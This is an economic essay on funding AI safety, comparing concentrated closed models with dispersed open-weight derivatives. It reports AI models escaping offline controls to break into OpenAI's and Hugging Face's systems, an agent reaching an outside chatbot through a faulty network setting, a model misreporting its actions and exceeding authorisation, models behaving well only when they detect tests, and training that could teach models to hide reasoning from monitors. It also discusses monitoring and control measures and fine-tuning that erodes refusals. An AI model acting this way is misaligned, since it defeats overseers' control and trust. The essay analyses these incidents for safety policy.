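Shared safety research, such as a common collection of cases in which agents failed, roughly follows the sum rule. B free rides, contributing nothing because A has already paid for more than B would have bought. A can free ride on outside money too. If a foundation gives $1 million, A can cut its own contribution to $1 million. A grant should therefore pay for work that nobody else would have done, and go to whoever can do it most cheaply.

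Safeguards on equally able models follow the weakest-link rule for access-driven harm, since an attacker can choose the least protected model. If A spends more than B, the extra spending does not reduce this harm. A grant would be more useful if it went to B, on condition that B spends it on top of its own $1 million. A would then have a reason to match B's new total of $2 million. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI. It compares this with disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start in any of them.

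The chance that at least one developer's safeguards fail tends to rise with the number of developers. If each developer of an equally able model has an independent 95% chance of keeping its safeguards intact, the chance that all of them succeed is 60% with ten developers and 8% with fifty. Cheaper compute could therefore increase access-driven harm by adding developers, even if each is as careful as before. If ten able models already lack safeguards, protecting one prevents almost no harm until the other nine are protected too. Unless someone can protect all ten, the money is better spent on defences that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as fixing vulnerable software.

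A published testing method is closer to a best shot, because everyone can use a good method once one team has developed it, and a worse method from another team adds little. Varian treats the best-shot case like the sum rule, with A paying for everything. But the example has a second stable outcome, in which B spends $1 million and A decides that developing a better method from scratch isn't worth the money. Under the sum rule, A could have added to B's work instead. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that the shortfall is largest under best shot, smaller under the sum rule and smallest under weakest link.

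Concentrating money on one team is best only if the funder knows which team will succeed. If five teams try different approaches and each has an independent 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that some safety research makes AI more capable, so publishing a breakthrough can spread dangerous abilities along with the protection. A method for testing models is probably less risky to share than a method for training more reliable ones.

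Laboratory evidence supports the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants contribute one after another under the three rules. As predicted, free riding was lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. AI developers are in a harder position than these participants because they can't easily see how much their competitors spend on safety or agree on what counts as safe. Safety can also be low even when there is little free riding. In the example, B contributes its full $1 million under the weakest-link rule, and the chance of failure is still 50%.

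### Why companies spend too little

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In the example, $36 million of the $49 million loss falls on people neither company is responsible for, so neither counts it when deciding how much to spend. If A and B merged, the combined company would count both their losses and spend $2.6 million on shared research. That is more than the $2 million A spends alone, but less than half of the $6 million that would be best for society. Companies in a more concentrated industry might therefore free ride less on safety but still spend far too little.

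Companies have reasons to prevent accidents that cost them money. Tsoy finds that competition makes the firms using a model spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The model's provider is more likely to spend too little, because its customers keep part of the gain. If ρ is 0.5, customers pay a flat fee, and they still do some safety training of their own, a provider that captures half the gain from its safety work collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Even Tsoy's broader measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

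Developers can also harm one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, for instance if a disaster led the public to demand severe restrictions. The careless developer would bear only part of that loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that firms that deploy agents without verifying the agents' work keep the gains while society bears much of the risk.

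Externalities can also lead companies to buy too much compute. In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), this can happen because each investor in AI capacity treats the common risk as fixed, although together they increase it. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would also discourage excess capacity, but a translation service would pay as much per chip as a company running dangerous experiments.

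Fines can target harm more directly. Varian shows that under the sum rule, a court should make the party that can prevent the failure at the lowest cost pay for everyone else's losses. If A had to pay the others' $40 million in losses, it would face the full $49 million and spend $6 million on safety. Under the weakest-link rule, he instead recommends a standard of care, with liability only for those who fall below it. Both remedies work only if the court can find the responsible company and the company can pay. A court would struggle to fine an anonymous developer who removes the refusals from a downloaded model and posts the result online, and a small company could go bankrupt before it had paid for a major disaster.

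*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) puts spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to 0% of world GDP, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budget. Low spending alone doesn't show that another dollar would do much good, because the money also needs useful projects to fund.

### Uncertain and irreversible harm

The marginal-value formula multiplies several estimates, so their errors multiply too. If the share reached, the fraction prevented and the carry-over could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. Testing a base model would still be worth more than testing a single derivative, because its estimated advantage is 500-fold. But when the estimates for two projects differ only fivefold, a team that ranks them by the formula could easily choose the wrong one.

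Jones shows how sensitive such results can be. He estimates how much of GDP it would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, counting only the lives of people now alive. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average answer is 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of them it is zero. By his approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × value of the avoidable risk > 1

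In his main case, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, there are ten years to act, and avoiding that risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which justifies a lot of spending. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The 0.5 is the most important number in the calculation, but it is largely a guess, because nobody has measured how effective spending is against a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

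The results of tests on today's models are uncertain too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it will pass, and the team will overestimate how much harm the test has prevented.

Testing a model before release matters more when the release can't be reversed. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every precaution before an open release more important. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw that would cause $500 million of harm, and a test before release would find the flaw 60% of the time. For an open model, the test prevents an expected $30 million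 of harm. If the model is closed and the developer would notice and fix the flaw after $25 million of harm, the same test prevents only $1.5 million. The test is therefore worth twenty times as much for the open model, even if both models would have the same number of users.

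## Where safety effort works when a few models do most of the work

When a few models handle most AI use, one developer's decision can protect a large share of all users. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex the next month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model didn't always describe its own actions accurately and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by trying to call outside tools.

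If OpenAI had released the model, each business that used it would have had to find these faults for itself. If 10,000 businesses had each spent two days of an engineer's time on this, at $1,000 a day, they would have spent $20 million in total to learn what OpenAI already knew. Many other businesses wouldn't have looked for the faults.

A developer's safety work can also cover most use of its models even as customers switch to cheaper ones. On the day OpenAI's decision became public, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model. 吕 reports that Anthropic gave it cybersecurity safeguards previously reserved for stronger models because its hacking abilities had come close to theirs. Many of Ramp's business customers had been moving to models in this price range to save money.

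If a developer's tests miss a flaw in a widely used model, the flaw can affect everyone who uses it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that looks at whole sequences of actions. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, it acknowledged that no set of evaluations reliably catches every failure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' safety policies commonly include evaluations during training, just before release, and after release.

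### Misuse that a single account would hide

A central provider can compare customers with one another. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search past traffic for people involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, and can combine evidence from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The distillation campaign against Claude used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged roughly 670 exchanges each. An ordinary customer could easily have that many, so someone who saw only one account might have noticed nothing. If the same people had spread their 16 million exchanges evenly over twenty hosts that don't share data, each host would have seen about 800,000 and might have missed the connection between the accounts.

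A provider with central control of a model can also give different customers different access. OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity and life-science abilities only to vetted experts, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one. A government can't make such a request about a model that anyone can download.

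### Early notice

Testing frontier models can give defenders early warning of abilities that cheaper models will have later. OpenAI's safety framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, with "Critical" above "High". In December 2025 the company was assuming its new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. On 7 August 2026 it determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

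OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the internal test on 18 August, and Astra was on sale by 11 September. If open-weight models still trail by the four to seven months that the UK government's AI institute estimated, ones comparable to Astra would appear between January and April 2027. The internal test gave OpenAI about a month more notice than the launch would have, and the announcement gave everyone else about three weeks more.

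Heim and Pilz call this period the critical period, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls it a "defender's window". The OpenAI paper recommends that governments help defenders use the time and that they strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. OpenAI would benefit from such a policy because it supplies AI to defenders, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If only a few developers can reach new abilities first, a public evaluator with access to their unreleased models can identify most of those abilities before release.

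### When a more accurate model makes decisions worse

People who rely on the same model share its mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates using its own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or using an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranked highest among those still available.

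In a simplified example, a strong candidate is worth 10 to either firm, an average one 4 and a weak one 0. The only possible mistake is ranking the strong candidate last, which staff do 20% of the time and the algorithm 8%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 6.80 | 6.56 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.28 | 6.60 |

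Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 6.60. They would have got 6.80 if both had kept their own staff. Both firms overlook the strong candidate 8% of the time with the algorithm, but only 4% of the time (20% × 20%) with separate staff, because the second firm usually notices the person the first one missed.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of staff accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that produces this result, provided two conditions hold:

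1. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either ranking is better on average than the second choice on that ranking. This makes a fresh opinion worth having.
2. The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker competitor leaves better candidates behind.

In the example, sharing an algorithm is better for everyone once its error rate falls below 4%. The loss arises because the firms compete for the same few people. A million users who ask one model to summarise their contracts aren't competing, so a more accurate model helps them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture didn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It left other models of monoculture for future work.

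The choice of model matters most to safety where one check is supposed to catch what another missed. If the same model writes a program and reviews it, it may miss the same flaw both times.

### Different models, similar errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using several models solves this problem. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

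| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the excess agreement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. But on the Hugging Face data, agreement was also about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A buyer who splits work between two of the best models may therefore get less protection than they would expect from using two separate suppliers.

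Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. They had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% got none, compared with only 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random.

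Concentration also had benefits in the simulation. Firms made the best hires when each used the latest model from a different company, because these models' greater accuracy outweighed their shared errors. When all firms used one model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose between them.

Correlated errors also affect safety testing, because developers often use AI models as judges of other models' output. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself, partly because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Adding more judges helps only a little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges and concluded that the ten provide about as much information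 as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula gives the same answer:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation stays at 0.21, twenty judges are equivalent to 4.0 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 4.8. A developer that doubled its monitoring compute by going from ten similar judges to twenty would gain about 16% more information. It would probably do better to spend the money on a different kind of check, such as limits on which files an agent can open.

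### One flaw, every customer

A mistake in a developer's training process can affect several products at once. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some training runs had accidentally rewarded models partly based on their written reasoning, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, an online summary of the announcement. Developers read that reasoning to detect bad behaviour, and a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. The error affected versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 across three product lines. OpenAI said it had found no clear sign that these models had become harder to monitor, and asked three outside groups to review its analysis.

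The developer of a closed model can repair it for every customer at once. But outages of a closed model are harder to work around, as Anthropic's customers found in spring 2026. When a host of a popular open model goes down, customers can usually switch to another host that runs the same model.

Outsiders depend on the developer for access and information. OpenAI has outside groups test its most capable models before release, and any employee can propose publishing an incident. If staff disagree, an internal safety group decides. A funder who wants independent evaluation of the leading models therefore has to pay for the work and get the developer's cooperation.

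### Models with no market share

Public market shares leave out the models that developers use themselves. Dylan Patel estimates that labs use about 60% of their compute for research and for preparing models for release. Labs use their most capable models for this work months before customers get access, and some of these models never go on sale.

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, the library of open models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞. A developer that divided its safety budget by market share would have spent nothing on that model. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its own report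 in August.

OpenAI had been monitoring its riskiest internal work, but not every internal run where a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the critical level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. The research model caused a serious incident before OpenAI judged that any of its models might have reached that level.

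OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company now trains frontier models without internet access and monitors all their activity in research and internal use. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment, so that staff can find weaknesses first. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

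Staff use brings new risks even though few people use the model, because the model can reach the internet and OpenAI's source code, internal Slack messages and infrastructure. Research can also involve many agents. OpenAI mentions a group of 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

A new central control can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone orders a halt. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, yet the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. A faster control would have saved very little of that time. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a likely breach of a critical security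 boundary within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, staff were slow to follow it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, developers would produce a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes this as a goal, because nobody can yet make such a case for AI as rigorously as engineers do for aircraft.

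### What monitoring costs when compute is expensive

Monitoring uses the same scarce chips as the models it watches. In August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead of its new system at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. Cheap detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute. The overhead is roughly:

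overhead = cost of the first check + share passed on × cost of the closer look

Suppose the first check adds 2% to compute use, and a closer look takes three times as much compute as the activity being investigated. If the first check flags 6% of activity for a closer look, the overhead is 2% + 18% = 20%. If a better first check flags only 1%, the overhead falls to 5%. Reducing false alarms could therefore save more compute than making the first check use less compute.

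The cost in dollars depends on what the company would otherwise do with the chips. The table gives the annual cost of monitoring one megawatt of compute.

| Overhead | At ordinary rents ($10m–15m per megawatt) | At SpaceX's rents ($25m–40m) | In lost sales (up to $50m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5m–0.75m | $1.25m–2m | $2.5m |
| 20% | $2m–3m | $5m–8m | $10m |

A lab that can rent more chips pays one of the first two amounts. If none are available, it has to take chips from customers or from research. If it takes them from customers, it could lose up to the amount in the last column, but probably less, because the customers it drops first are likely to be the least profitable. If it takes them from research, it loses experiments instead of sales.

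OpenAI was short of capacity in September 2026. It temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The newsletter thezvi quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in August that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. At least some of that compute could probably have served paying customers.

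OpenAI hasn't said how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring 1,000 megawatts at the full 20% would take 200 megawatts, which would cost $2 billion to $3 billion a year at ordinary rents. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

A company with a high markup can afford monitoring much more easily. Suppose a lab earns $50 million per megawatt, pays $15 million in rent and spends 10% of its revenue on other costs, which leaves $30 million. If monitoring requires 20% more compute, it adds $3 million in rent and leaves the lab with $27 million. A host of open models that earns $20 million per megawatt, with the same rent and cost share, has only $3 million left before monitoring, so the same overhead would take all of it. But OpenAI's figure is for internal work with some of its most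 capable models. A host whose customers mostly summarise documents could use much lighter monitoring.

Little public data exists on what outside evaluators pay for compute, so it is hard to say whether high prices exclude any of them. A rough calculation suggests that testing agents on the best models is expensive. OpenRouter's averages are 112 turns per agent conversation and 86,200 tokens per request, so one conversation uses about 9.7 million tokens if each turn is one request. At Fable 5's average price of $20 per million tokens, that would cost about $190 per conversation, or about $190,000 for a test with 1,000 conversations. The same test on a cheap model at 50 cents per million would cost less than $5,000. Discounts for cached tokens could reduce both bills considerably.

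Evaluators who test released models through an API pay token prices, which fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. Expensive chips are a bigger problem for evaluators who run open models themselves. Evaluators can't get access to an unreleased model just by paying for it.

### What a delayed release costs

Delaying its best model for safety can leave a lab with less revenue to outbid others for chips. Suppose a new model would raise a lab's sales from $50 billion to $60 billion a year. A three-month delay would cost the lab $2.5 billion, enough to rent 100 megawatts of compute for a year at $25 million per megawatt.

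Dylan Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the regulation that labs advocate slows those labs much more than it slows Chinese developers of open models. If safety didn't matter, he said, the leading labs could earn $100 million or more per megawatt and pay $50 million in rent, which almost nobody else could match.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a lab can lose ground to competitors if it slows down alone, and that OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI therefore wants developers to agree on capability thresholds that none of them would pass without showing that their safeguards work. The proposal doesn't yet define the first threshold or how a developer would pass it. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want shared rules, since they would reduce the disadvantage of its caution.

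Anthropic took a different view in August, arguing in a risk report that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its existing safeguards held. It released Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI's delay became public, which shows how a competitor can benefit when one lab slows down alone.

Outside observers disagreed about how much the pause meant. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and said a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, not wait for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said its strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. After OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff in July, thezvi welcomed the decision but warned that a developer who keeps patching successive problems is "sitting on a time bomb".

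The commercial damage in autumn 2026 was probably smaller than Patel's argument implies. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, and then all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Both pauses were short, although its largest planned training run was still on hold in August, and the shelved model may have cost it more than the pauses did. OpenAI was also turning away new Pro subscribers because it lacked chips. A better model would have attracted more customers than OpenAI could serve, so the main loss may have been the chance to charge higher prices.

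A long delay could have a larger effect, including on who uses which models. If the leading labs can't bid as much for chips, hosts of open models can rent more. Some customers will then move to these models, which their developers can't monitor or withdraw.

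## Where safety effort works when use is spread over many derived models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If it had a similar fault, OpenAI could stop offering it, but every existing copy would keep working.

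The developer also can't monitor people who run a downloaded model themselves, or stop them from switching off any filter that came with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that open release makes AI-generated content harder to label. A company that serves a closed model can watermark every image, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out.

The developer can still publish a corrected version, but the fix reaches a derived model only if that model's maker adopts it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes one IBM model with 146 derivatives in a family tree five generations deep. If half of the developers at each step rebuild their models on the corrected version, the fix reaches half of the first generation, a quarter of the second and an eighth of the third.

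### Safeguards that weaken without anyone intending it

Companies tune models to save money or to teach them about their own business, and most don't want to make them less safe. But in 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that even tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make models refuse fewer harmful requests.

Later studies found the same effect in other settings. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two models with 7 billion parameters became easier to misuse after training on maths problems, film reviews or computer code. Adding some harmful examples to the data made the problem worse. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports similar damage in models that process images and finds that further training on harmless examples repaired only part of it.

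One explanation is that refusal training changes a model only superficially. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that it mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the parameters, so later training can easily overwrite it. The paper also notes that filters for harmful text don't catch the harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. A company therefore can't protect its model just by checking its training data for harmful material.

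A model may still be able to recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart from a tuned model's internal activity after the model had begun to refuse less. If this holds for other models, a company could use a simple detector on this activity to block harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

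How much protection survives depends on the model and the data, so the 50% carry-over assumed in the earlier example of testing base models could be much too high for refusals. The remedy is to test the model again after tuning. Running 500 test requests of 2,000 tokens each on a small model priced at 20 cents per million tokens costs 20 cents in compute. Paying someone to write the tests and read the failures costs far more.

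### Many models, few origins

Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), but only a tiny fraction of them are heavily used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It found that the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 different models in total, made up about 0.15% of the models on the site and accounted for half of all downloads.

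If an automated safety test costs $2,000, testing those 2,875 models would have cost $5.75 million, or about $1.1 million a year. Testing all 1.88 million models then on the site would have cost $3.8 billion. Half of the downloads doesn't necessarily mean half of the harm, because software repeatedly downloads some old models that hardly anyone uses any more, and many popular models only sort or label text.

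New derived language models come from a more concentrated set of base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. These percentages cover only derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models, and only derivatives with more than five downloads, so they don't describe everything on Hugging Face. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that five organisations' models accounted for a growing share of fine-tunes in 2025, even though many more companies were releasing open models.

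In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. It put Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Together, the three companies' models had roughly 292,000 derivatives. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen alone had over 300,000. It may count differently or include models on other sites.

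These numbers support spending on base models, but testers can't treat Qwen as one model, because Alibaba has released more than 460 open models under that name. By Hugging Face's count, each has about 330 derivatives on average. The leading family can also change quickly. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, so by then a programme that tested only Meta's models would have missed most new derivatives.

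A flaw in a popular base model can spread to its derivatives, much as a flaw in a popular closed model reaches all its customers, but the makers of derivatives may not learn about it. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's documentation is about half as long as its parent's, and that the wording of about 30% of derived models' documentation suggests software generated it. Developers also often release derivatives of Google's Gemma models under licences without Gemma's use restrictions, although Google's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms. A base developer can't rely on its warnings reaching the people who use the final product.

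### Safety work that survives further training

Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal some of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data would give more lasting protection.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data. For the others, software first removed documents related to biological weapons. More than 90% of documents passed a keyword search and were kept immediately. The stricter filter discarded all the rest. In the other version, a small AI classifier checked some of the rest and kept those it classified as harmless.

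The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did little better than guessing on the harder form of a test that uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training.

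The result for ordinary tuning matters more to most businesses. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. For this one kind of harm, close to 100% of the filtering's protection carried over to the tuned models.

Filtering also took little compute, with the classifier using less than 1% of the amount used to train the model. That percentage should be even smaller for a larger model, because the classifier reads each document once whatever the model's size. The filter's mistakes are probably a bigger problem than its compute use. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents, many of them harmless, and standard tests might not show everything the model lost.

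A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt, and none of the defences the team tried withstood every combination of attacks. The models tested were much weaker than current frontier models, which might be able to work out some of the missing facts from harmless material.

High compute prices would add little protection. Tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens costs about $130 at Tinker's price. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data would be harder to get, since other researchers had spent over $200,000 building the data and questions that O'Brien's team used in its harmless test.

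Filtering seems to work best for specialised scientific knowledge. It has been much less successful against tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Casper and colleagues also report that another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so the method's details matter. Cybersecurity is particularly difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A developer could hardly remove everything useful for breaking into software and still have a good programming model.

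### What outsiders gain from open weights

Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed outside researchers to study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Some of this work, such as examining a model's internal activity, is impossible through an ordinary API.

Open models also make users less dependent on a few companies. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and a security team can adapt a model to its own systems without waiting for a supplier's permission. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists these benefits and cites *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Z.ai, one of the framework's two authors, develops open models and so has an interest in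 that conclusion. But the framework says that general benefits can't settle whether a specific frontier model should be open.

The case for outside scrutiny would be stronger if developers published more than weights. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Outsiders can test how an open model behaves, but they cannot easily check whether the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data unless they can see that data.

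Outside scrutiny is most useful against faults that developers want to fix. If a tester finds that a popular base model gives bad medical advice, the developer can correct the next version and companies can avoid the current one. Scrutiny helps less with deliberate misuse, because people who misuse a model can keep using the faulty version.

### Model-sharing sites and the deepfake trade

Most derived models reach the public through a few websites. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described Hugging Face, which then hosted about 300,000 models, as a possible "chokepoint" for AI policy. A site can require documentation, test popular uploads, and remove models or ban the people who post them, but it cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

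In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied derived image models that produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai, and people had downloaded these models 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

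About 80% of the Celebrity models were LoRA adapters. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. This training needs only a few photographs and a good home computer, so the price of renting chips hardly matters. Because the photographs supply the person's likeness, removing pictures of that person from the base model's training data would do little to prevent such adapters.

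Like the base models, the deepfakes came from few sources. All the Celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded one each. The other 1,407 accounts had uploaded 96% of the models, including 975 from a single account. Civitai could have removed most of the supply by acting against a small group of uploaders, although some of them would have opened new accounts.

At the time, Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but didn't clearly ban models that could produce them. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content that depicted people without their consent, yet the researchers found nearly 200 such models on the site. Civitai was much stricter about children, and evidently could enforce a rule when it made one a priority. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no realistic models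 of minors.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study, so the ban probably made such models harder to find, even though many remained available. The ban would have worked better if both sites had acted together.

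Lawmakers mostly targeted the images. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain went further and made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, effective in early 2026. Neither measure depends on which model made the image, so both can also apply to images from closed services, some of which have produced such deepfakes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, from its app store over sexualised deepfakes.

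### Hosts and deployers

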